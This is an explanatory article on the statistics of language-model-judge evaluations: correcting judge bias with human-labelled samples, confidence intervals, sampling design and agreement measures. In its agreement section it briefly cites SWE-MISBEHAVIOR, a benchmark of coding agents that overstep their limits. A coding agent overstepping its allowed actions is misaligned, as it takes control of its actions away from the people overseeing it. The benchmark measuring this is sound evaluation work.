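# Human validation samples and confidence intervals for evaluations scored by a language-model judge

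## What a judge's score measures and why its own error bar misleads

Developers evaluate a language model by giving it a set of prompts and grading its outputs. When the prompt is a multiple-choice question or a coding task with tests, a program can do the grading. A summary, a support chat or a long agent run needs a reader to decide whether it is good, and human readers are slow and expensive. Many teams therefore give the output and grading instructions to a second language model, which returns a verdict. Researchers call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge" and the grading model the judge.

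A judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but its verdicts differ from those of people, often in a consistent direction. Researchers can correct the judge's score by having people label a small random sample of the same outputs and measuring how the judge errs on that sample. The confidence interval around the corrected score then has to account for the judge's errors as well as chance variation from sampling. Yet in one analysis of papers on text generation, fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against human judgment (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*).

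### Verdicts, raw scores and true rates

A judge can return pass or fail, a rating on a scale, or a preference between two outputs, and the format affects the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers, fifty times in each format. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, but the same judges still named winners when they had to choose.

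The raw judge score is the average of the judge's verdicts, whatever their format. With pass/fail verdicts, it is the share of outputs that the judge passes. Evaluators usually want to know the true rate, which is the share that people would pass if they labelled all outputs of the kind under evaluation. The judge's sensitivity and specificity link the two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. A lenient judge has high sensitivity and low specificity, and a strict judge has the reverse.

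Take 1,000 outputs with a true rate of 60%, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the example that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through. Of the 600 good outputs the judge passes 540. Of the 400 bad ones it fails 280 and passes the other 120. That makes 660 passes, a raw judge score of 66%. In general:

expected raw score = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

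Good outputs that the judge fails lower the score, and bad outputs that it passes raise it. This judge fails 10% of good outputs and passes 30% of bad ones, so the two effects balance when 0.1 × true rate equals 0.3 × (1 − true rate), at a true rate of 75%. The raw score is too high below that rate (a true rate of 20% yields 42%) and too low above it (90% yields 84%). The raw score also shrinks differences between models. It moves 0.6 points for each one-point change in the true rate, a slope called Youden's J that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A model that improves from 60% to 70% therefore appears to improve only from 66% to 72%.

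Real judges show how much this matters. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, measured sensitivity and specificity for 27 judges of computer-use agents, which are models that operate a browser, phone or desktop. People passed 43% of the 1,019 agent runs. Putting the published error rates of four of these judges into the formula gives the raw score that each would report for the same runs:

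| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score at a true rate of 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 74% |

Haiku makes more mistakes than Opus, but its raw score is closer to the true success rate because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel at that rate. This cancellation depends on the true rate. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time and Haiku's error rates stayed the same, Haiku's raw score would be 67%.

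Most of the 27 judges tend to be lenient, and pooled across judges, wrong passes outnumber wrong fails three to one. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes the same imbalance as "agreeableness bias". But judges may not be lenient on every task, and overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten current models check 600 answers to difficult questions against a reference answer. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that were wrong passes differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the "correct" label for 553 of the 600 items came from the judges' own near-unanimous votes.

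Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also works for pairwise choices if one replaces the true rate with the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given model. Ratings need a separate error rate for each combination of human grade and judge grade, but the distortion is of the same kind. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favours the middle of a six-grade scale for conference papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that grade to about 312.

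### The conventional error bar

The following example recurs throughout. A team has 2,000 outputs from one model, each answering a different prompt. People label a random m = 200 of them, and the judge scores those too. The judge alone scores the other n = 1,800 and passes 68% of them.

Another 1,800 prompts would have produced a slightly different percentage. The standard error describes the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate it is

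√(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n) = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,800) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, here from 65.8% to 70.2%. The "95%" means that if the team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, 95% of the intervals built this way should contain the true value. The proportion that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be far below the nominal 95%.

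This calculation reached language-model evaluation fairly recently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argued that evaluations are experiments and that researchers should analyse them as such. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population, which Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the "question universe". The observed score is an estimate of the average score over that population, which is the quantity that matters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 3-point gap between two models may come from which problems were selected. Miller also gave formulas for questions that come in related groups and for comparing two models on the same questions.

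*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that adoption of error bars has been uneven. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) says that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench come with no confidence interval, and that the error bars on several other benchmarks include only the variation between repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks.

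Miller's formulas account for the choice of questions and for randomness in the model's answers, but they assume that every answer is graded correctly. That assumption is reasonable for multiple-choice questions and code graded by tests, but Lee and colleagues argue that it fails when a language model does the grading.

To see the consequence in the running example, suppose that the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. By the formula above, an expected raw score of 68% then corresponds to a true rate of 63.3%, which lies outside the interval of 65.8% to 70.2%. Scoring more outputs makes matters worse:

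| Outputs scored by the judge | 95% interval around 68% | Approximate coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 61.2% to 74.8% | 73% |
| 1,800 | 65.8% to 70.2% | 1% |
| 18,000 | 67.3% to 68.7% | 0% |

As n grows, the interval narrows around 68%, the share that this judge would pass if it scored every possible output. The gap of almost five points between that share and the true rate doesn't shrink. The smallest sample does best only because its interval happens to be wide enough to include the true rate.

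Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with this judge, using 1,000 outputs per test and 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The conventional interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those rates. Messing tested conventional intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals from one judge and one prompt wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000. Coverage was measured against the average over three judges and five wordings. The test could not detect errors that all three judges share, so coverage of the human verdict could be lower still.

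Close agreement between judge and people does not make the conventional interval reliable either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often standard tests on uncorrected judge scores report a difference where none exists. On rating data, under most measures of agreement, the tests still produced too many false alarms at an agreement of 0.90, and the excess disappeared only above 0.99.

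### Where the error comes from

Five sources of error make a reported score differ from the true rate, and spending money to reduce one often does not reduce the others.

| Source of error | More outputs scored by the judge | Repeated judge runs on the same outputs | More human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the sample happens to contain | Reduce it, if the prompts are new | No effect | Reduce it only within the labelled sample |
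| Randomness in the model's answers | Reduce it | No effect | Reduce it only within the labelled sample |
| Randomness in the judge's verdicts | Reduce it | Reduce it | No effect on the raw score |
| Consistent judge error | No effect | No effect | Make it measurable, so that a correction can remove most of it |
| Human labelling error | No effect | No effect | Reduce random slips, but not a shared misreading |

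The conventional interval already covers the top three rows. Each of the 1,800 outputs brings a new prompt, a new answer and a new verdict, so the spread of the verdicts reflects all three kinds of chance. Several answers to the same prompt help less than new prompts do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and rerunning a model on the same questions reduces only the noise in its answers. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, a second answer per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

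A judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, though the pairs were deliberately close. Sun and colleagues saw 6–9% of verdicts flip when they reran a judge on identical input. The judges' aggregate accuracy stayed stable because flips in both directions largely cancel over many outputs, so repeated runs do little to improve an overall score. Taking a majority vote can even make an error more likely. If a judge passes a particular bad output in 70% of runs, a majority vote over many runs will pass it almost every time.

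Consistent error is a larger problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges on the same outputs and found the spread between judges two to four times as large as the spread between repeated runs of one judge. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.91 ± 0.13 out of ten on the 80 questions of the MT-Bench conversation benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and 9.62 ± 0.12 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both intervals are narrow and far from overlapping, so at least one misses the score people would have given.

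Using several judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Zhu and colleagues rotate a panel of five through the questions, which cancels the average differences between its members at no extra cost, but, as they acknowledge, any leniency that all five share remains in the result. Shared errors are common. In Sun and colleagues' study, the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult runs, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point. Disagreement among judges can show that at least some of them are wrong, but finding the human verdict requires human labels.

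The human labels also contain errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected ten human ratings per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.86 for sentiment and only 0.68 for toxicity. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label every run independently and sent disputed labels to two senior reviewers, which took roughly 800 hours in total. This work removes careless mistakes and settles ambiguous cases. But if all the annotators misunderstand the instructions in the same way, their misunderstanding becomes part of the "true rate", and no correction of the judge will reveal it.

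## Drawing the sample and collecting the human labels

A labelled sample can correct the judge's score only if it resembles the outputs the team wants to report on and people labelled it independently of the judge. Statistics applied afterwards can rarely repair mistakes made at this stage, and some mistakes can't be detected from the data. The steps below are in the order a team would carry them out.

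### Stating the population and the question

A true rate is a share of a particular set of outputs, so the team first writes down which set. "Replies from the support model" could mean replies to real customers in March or replies to a fixed list of test prompts, with or without the runs that crashed. The choice affects the true rate. If 5% of runs crash, a true rate of 63.3% among the rest is 60.2% among all runs.

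The question given to annotators needs the same care, because "Did the reply solve the problem?" and "Is the reply accurate?" have different true rates. Teams that skip this step tend to notice the omission when two colleagues compute different pass rates from the same data, or when an annotator asks whether a refusal counts as a failure.

### Drawing outputs at random

The team lists every output in the population, gives each a random number and labels the 200 with the lowest numbers. It keeps the long and confusing ones, because the sample is no longer random if an annotator skips a tedious output and takes the next on the list.

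The usual corrections require that the choice of which outputs get human labels not depend on what the label would be or on the judge's verdict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Convenience samples, such as the shortest outputs, and samples of "interesting" cases can both violate it.

The damage depends on the correction. The error-rate correction takes the formula for the expected raw score and solves it for the true rate, using the sensitivity and specificity found in the labelled sample. The difference correction adds the sample's average human-minus-judge difference to the raw score. Suppose again that the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 and passes 68% of the judge-only set, whose true rate is 63.3%. Leaving chance aside, the corrections give:

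| How the team chose the labelled sample | Judge's pass rate in the sample | Error-rate correction | Difference correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Half from the judge's passes, half from its fails | 50% | 79.9% | 69.8% |
| From user complaints, 80% of them about truly bad outputs | 42% | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| Short outputs only, where the judge has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.9 | 64% | 68.2% | 67.5% |

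Taking half the sample from outputs the judge failed makes the judge's specificity look too high and its sensitivity too low, and both corrected scores end up further from the truth than the raw 68%. The error-rate correction still works with user complaints in the sample, but only because the example assumes that the judge errs on them at its usual rates. Real users may well complain most about bad outputs that look fine at first glance, which are also hard for a judge to score correctly.

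A simple check is to compare the judge's pass rate in the labelled sample with its pass rate in the judge-only set. With a random sample of 200 labelled outputs, the two rates should differ by less than about seven percentage points 95% of the time. The check flags the second and third samples but misses the short outputs, where the judge's pass rate is nearly the same as usual and only its error rates differ.

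A team can deliberately oversample some groups if it knows the probability with which it picked each output, because it can then weight the labels to undo the distortion. Without known probabilities, the team has to model how the outputs were selected. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that existing methods for combining a few human ratings with many model ratings lose valid coverage when the human-rated sample is biased, and it develops an estimator that adjusts for the selection. Such an adjustment can use only characteristics the team recorded.

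### Hiding the judge's verdict and fixing the rubric

Annotators should see the prompt, the output and the rubric, but not the judge's verdict or its explanation. People who see a plausible suggestion tend to accept it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises this concern about annotators who review labels suggested by a language model, including when the annotators' labels are used to test other systems.

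Suppose that annotators who see the judge's verdict adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise disagree. Either correction then moves 30% of the way back to the raw score, from 63.3% to 64.7%, and the judge looks more accurate than it is. A team can't detect this anchoring from the labels alone, because a good judge also produces high agreement. To detect it, the team can show annotators the verdict for a random half of a pilot batch and compare agreement between the halves.

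The annotators of *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of clues about speakers' characteristics, saw the model's labels only after making their own initial judgments. The later comparison was useful because it showed, for example, that the model had correctly marked an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that the annotators had overlooked. But if a team revisits only the disagreements, it misses the errors that people and judge share, and every pass/fail label it changes raises the measured agreement. A fairer review also includes a random share of the cases where the two agreed, and doesn't tell reviewers which cases those are.

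The team should develop the rubric using practice outputs, then freeze it before labeling the sample. Annotators refine their standards as they read, and if they add a rule at output 120, the labels before and after it follow different definitions of "good". If the outputs are in random order, this shift can appear as a drift in the pass rate from early to late labels. It can also appear when annotators relabel some early outputs and contradict their first labels. If the rubric has to change, annotators need to relabel the earlier outputs.

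### Separating tuning from measurement

Teams often edit a judge's prompt until its verdicts match a set of human labels, which makes the judge's error look too small when measured on those same labels. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which truly agrees with people on 80% of outputs, and keeps the one that agrees best on 200 labels. Each measured agreement has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the 20 results are independent, the best is on average 1.9 standard errors too high, or about 85%. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still makes the correction for judge error too small. The inflation can be detected as a drop in agreement on fresh labels.

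There is little direct evidence on judges, but benchmarks have a similar problem. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, note that a test set gives an unbiased error rate only if developers trained the model without knowledge of the test set, which is rarely true. They cite a study that rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but the ranking of models barely changed. By analogy, labels already used to tune a judge may still be good enough for choosing between judge prompts, but they are poorly suited to estimating the error rates that a correction needs.

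The remedy is to split the human labels at random before tuning the judge. A team with 250 labels might use 50 to edit the judge's prompt and supply its worked examples, and keep the other 200 to measure the judge once.

### Labels that come in groups

Suppose the 200 labelled outputs come from only 40 prompts, with five outputs each. Outputs from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and Miller gives a standard error that allows for this. With s for the score of a labelled output and s̄ for the average score, it is

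clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/m²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs from the same prompt. If outputs in a group don't resemble each other, the products cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

With equal groups of k outputs there are m × (k − 1) such pairs, and each product averages the within-prompt correlation times the variance of a single score. The squared standard error therefore grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

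design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × correlation

With k = 5 labels per group and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 labels give as much information as 200 / 2.2 ≈ 91 independent ones. At a true rate of 63.3%, the standard error of the human pass rate rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points. A team that ignored the grouping would report an interval of ±6.7 points instead of the correct ±9.9, and that interval would contain the true rate about 81% of the time.

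A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller reports results for MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that poses the same 250 questions in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05.

When the labelled sample is used to correct a judge, s should be the human-minus-judge difference, because a judge that misreads a prompt may score all five answers to it wrongly. Labelling one output from each of 200 prompts is better still, because it avoids the problem.

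Labels from the same annotator are also correlated, since a lenient person is lenient on every output. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling existing ratings. They simulated one model that answers as people do and another with 30% of its responses scrambled, then estimated how many ratings a test needs to distinguish them. In one dataset, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 comments for toxicity. Comparing the models' accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. These figures are approximate because the study tested only widely spaced numbers of ratings.

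Small differences between annotators can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose five people label 40 outputs each, and their personal pass rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. The correlation between labels from the same person is then only 0.05, but the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 200 labels are worth only 68 independent ones. With twenty people labelling ten outputs each, they would be worth 138. This loss applies if the team wants to know what people of this kind would say in general. If it cares only about these five people's verdicts, it can treat them as fixed and assign the outputs to them at random. In both cases, it should record who labelled each output.

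### One label or several

With money for 200 labels, a team can label 200 outputs once or 100 outputs twice. Labeling more outputs once is usually better for estimating an average, because a new output reduces both annotator noise and the chance variation in which outputs the team drew, while a second label reduces only annotator noise. If each annotator disagrees with the majority view on 10% of outputs, the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 outputs and 4.4 points with 100. With these numbers, a second label is the better use of money only if producing a new output costs more than about 3.3 times the price of a label, as a long agent run might.

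Dorner and Hardt prove a related result for comparing two pass/fail classifiers. With a large enough budget, labelling more items once each gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion settings found no counterexample at smaller budgets. Exceptions arise when unlabelled data is expensive and in some unusual cases, such as when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

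Using a single label per output is more of a problem when the team reports a rate, because random labelling mistakes pull a pass rate towards 50%. In the example above, they turn a majority pass rate of 63.3% into 60.7%, and labelling more outputs doesn't correct this. In a comparison, the same mistakes shrink the gap between two classifiers to 80% of its size but don't reverse it, so Dorner and Hardt can tolerate them. Taking a majority vote over three labels per output would bring the rate back to 62.6%, but would triple the labelling cost.

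A reasonable compromise is to have one person label every sampled output and a second person label a random 50 of them. If each person disagrees with the majority label 10% of the time, the two will disagree with each other on about 18% of outputs. A much higher disagreement rate is a reason to revise the rubric using new practice outputs before paying for more labels.

### When competent people differ

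Labelers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose everyone passes the same 60% of outputs in one set, while in a second set 60% of people pass each output. The average individual verdict gives a pass rate of 60% for both sets. The majority verdict gives 60% for the first set and 100% for the second, even though 40% of people would fail each output in the second set. The team has to decide in advance which of these verdicts defines its true rate. Publishing only the majority labels hides how much the two rates differ.

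Collecting more labels per output makes sense when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend labeling more items to match the majority verdict, but using more raters per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of views. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible on a fixed budget.

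The simulations behind Korn and Welty's advice need careful interpretation. On a budget of 1,000 ratings, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) separated two models by their full spread of toxicity ratings most clearly with 120 raters per comment. That leaves about eight comments, too few to represent comments in general. At the same budget, five raters per comment gave the narrowest confidence interval. Pandita, Korn and colleagues also report that they had not validated the results on newly collected data.

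Sometimes even one person finds both verdicts defensible, but the form may allow only one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked judges either by agreement with forced single answers or by agreement with "response sets", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Judges picked by the forced answers performed up to 31% worse in use than those picked by response sets.

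The reason is that people and judges break ties differently. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge that answered "no" would also have accepted "yes" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. On this task, one standard agreement measure favoured a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by a further 28 percentage points. The study's weakness is that its datasets held no human response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how people break ties. They varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the judges.

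They also prove that the number of tied ratings cannot be determined from forced answers alone. The easiest fix is a rubric with a rule for doubtful cases, for instance one that defines when to use a "maybe" option. Where forced labels already existed, collecting both forced and unforced answers on 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

If both verdicts are defensible for 20% of outputs and people pass half of those, a rule of "pass if in doubt" raises the true pass rate by ten points, and "fail if in doubt" lowers it by ten. Either shift is larger than the ±6.7 points of sampling error from 200 independent human labels.

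Some practitioners prefer to avoid disagreement between labellers. Willison (2024) summarises advice from Hamel Husain, who writes on building AI products, to have a single domain expert answer a yes/no question and explain each answer, because one person's labels are more consistent. This works well for improving a product whose standard the expert sets. But the evaluation then treats that expert's pass rate as the true rate, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that another expert would judge differently.

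Human labels can be wrong, and a judge that contradicts them is sometimes right, as *WhoSaidIt* shows. The usual reply to this objection is to claim only that the corrected score estimates what a stated group of people would decide under a stated rubric. Lee and colleagues define their target this way and assume that annotators agree or that a protocol fixed in advance settles their disputes.

The reply is sound, but it makes the result only as useful as the group and the rubric. A pass rate from crowd workers who spend two minutes per answer is weak evidence of whether medical advice is safe. When a question has a checkable answer, the team should check it, by running the code or giving a specialist time to consult the sources, and use the result as the label. Otherwise the reported claim should name the group, as in "five trained support agents, applying version 2 of the rubric, would pass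 an estimated 63% of March's replies". Customers might pass a different share of the same replies, and measuring the difference requires labels from customers.

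## Measuring how well the judge agrees with people

Once people have labelled the sample, the team can count how often the judge's verdicts match theirs. In the running example the counts are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The judge passes 66% of the sample, close to the 68% it passes in the judge-only set. Evaluators usually summarize a table like this with a single statistic, and which of two judges looks better can depend on the statistic they choose.

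### What the common measures capture

Agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and people give the same verdict, here (108 + 56) / 200 = 82%. It is easy to explain, but it counts wrong passes and wrong fails alike. The judge makes 24 wrong passes and 12 wrong fails, so its score on the sample is six points too high. If all 36 mistakes had been wrong passes, agreement would still be 82%, but the score would be 18 points too high.

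Some agreement arises by chance. A judge that passed a random 66% of outputs would match people on 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 53.2% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the judge covers:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62

Kappa is most useful for comparing the judge with a second human annotator on the same outputs. Like agreement, it doesn't show which way the judge errs.

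Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60 here, so the raw score shows 60% of a true difference between models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J for this reason, or by the average of sensitivity and specificity (here 80%), which ranks judges identically. In its 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing by this average picked the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain agreement. Fiedler also treats a low J as a warning sign when comparing models.

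The squared correlation between the two columns of verdicts is

(108 × 56 − 12 × 24)² / (120 × 80 × 132 × 68) ≈ 0.39

The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that this is roughly the fraction of human labels the judge can save when the judge-only set is large. Correlation ignores any constant shift, so a judge that added ten points to every human rating would still correlate perfectly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), both of the small judges tested correlated positively with human ratings, but one scored 9.5 points too high on average and the other 23.

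### High agreement when nearly everything passes

Agreement is least informative when one verdict dominates. The table below applies the same error rates to outputs of which people pass 95%, and adds a judge that passes everything without reading it:

| | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge, people pass 60% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Example judge, people pass 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
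| Judge that passes everything, people pass 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The useless judge has the highest agreement. Its low kappa shows that it is useless, but kappa also falls by nearly half for the example judge, whose error rates have not changed. Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, even though the two sets of ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

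Some evaluators respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For pass/fail verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. The judge that passes everything would get 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1, while the example judge would get 0.78 and 0.87. Both measures therefore score the useless judge higher, so a team that uses them should also report sensitivity and specificity.

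The paradox also explains fewer low kappas than people sometimes claim. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations involving file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. Rarity can push kappa close to zero, but with two categories kappa is negative only when J is negative too. On those labels, the judge flagged real violations at a lower rate than harmless behaviour. With only a handful of violations, this could be bad luck or a judge that can't recognise them, and more violations would have to be labelled to tell which.

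The right measure depends on what the team will do with the judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 labelled items, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher agreement with the human labels (90% to 85%) and a higher kappa, which works out at 0.42 to 0.38. A has a higher Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49), which is the share of violations caught minus the share of non-violations wrongly flagged. This makes A the better choice for comparing models by their raw scores. For correcting a single model's score with human labels, the two judges are about equally useful, because the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is about 0.18 for both.

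J doesn't depend on the pass rate, but it can change with the material being judged. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge another model's answers to benchmark questions and found a J of 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges on several benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on one and twentieth on another. A published agreement figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will agree with people on a new task.

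Published agreement rates and kappas may be calculated from different outputs. On MT-Bench, where people compare chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found agreement of 79–85% but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if each answer wins about half the time, 85% agreement on wins and losses gives a kappa of 0.70, which is above the range they found.

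### Intervals for sensitivity and specificity

All of these figures are estimates from a sample. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors works poorly for shares near 0% or 100%. If a judge catches 20 failures out of 20, for example, it runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share p of k outputs, with z = 1.96, it is

centre = (p + z²/2k) / (1 + z²/k)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/k) × √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k² )

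With 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For the running example it gives:

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 164 of 200 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| Sensitivity | 108 of 120 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Specificity | 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |

Specificity has the widest interval because it depends on only the 80 outputs that people failed. Combining the intervals for sensitivity and specificity gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.70 for J. All these intervals assume independent labels, so labels that come in groups need wider intervals.

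The number of outputs that receive the rarer verdict limits what a sample can establish. Suppose people had failed only 20 of the 200 outputs and the judge had also failed 16 of those. Its specificity would be 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%. Labelling more outputs that people pass would not narrow that interval. Halving its width would take about 80 failures, which at this pass rate means labelling 800 outputs.

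How much this matters depends on the claim. With a failure rate of 10%, wrong passes would add between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points to the raw pass rate. A team comparing writing styles might tolerate that, but a safety team might not, because the judge could be missing between 8% and 42% of failures.

### Checking agreement and then trusting the raw score

Many teams have people label a small sample, report how well the judge agrees with them, and then publish the raw judge score for everything else. There is a reasonable case for this, because people also disagree with one another, and a team that would have accepted labels from one more annotator has little reason to refuse a judge that labels as well as a person.

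*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a formal test of whether a judge agrees with human annotators about as well as they agree with each other. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each annotator in turn and compares, item by item, how closely the judge and that person match the remaining annotators. The judge beats that person if a significance test shows that it matches better, or worse by less than a set margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human labels and ranges from 10 percentage points for crowd workers to 20 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

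On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But the test needs the same annotators to label many of the same items, which crowdsourced data often doesn't provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws panels of three human labels per item, replaces one label with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

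These tests distinguish good labellers from bad ones. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets had known correct answers, and the average person labelled 94% of its items correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. A test result means little if people barely agree among themselves. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a chance-corrected scale, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

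Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers can confidently rely on the annotations of a model that passes the alternative annotator test. This is fair for individual labels but not for an average score. Suppose the true pass rate is 60% and each of three annotators mislabels a random 10% of outputs. A judge that passes every good output and 20% of the bad ones is right on 92% of outputs, more than any of the annotators. On 100 outputs, with the margin for experts, it would pass the test almost every time. It would also slightly raise the panel agreement that AltRA-Test measures, from 0.63 to 0.64. But it passes 68% of outputs, eight points above the true rate. The annotators make more mistakes, but they fail some good outputs and pass some bad ones, so their errors largely cancel and their average pass rate is 58%.

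### What recent evaluations checked

Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report enough detail to work out what conclusions their validation checks can support. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. They also trained an automated grader. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used judges to compare medical models and validated the judges against clinicians' preferences. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, and a judge decides whether each response counts as abstaining.

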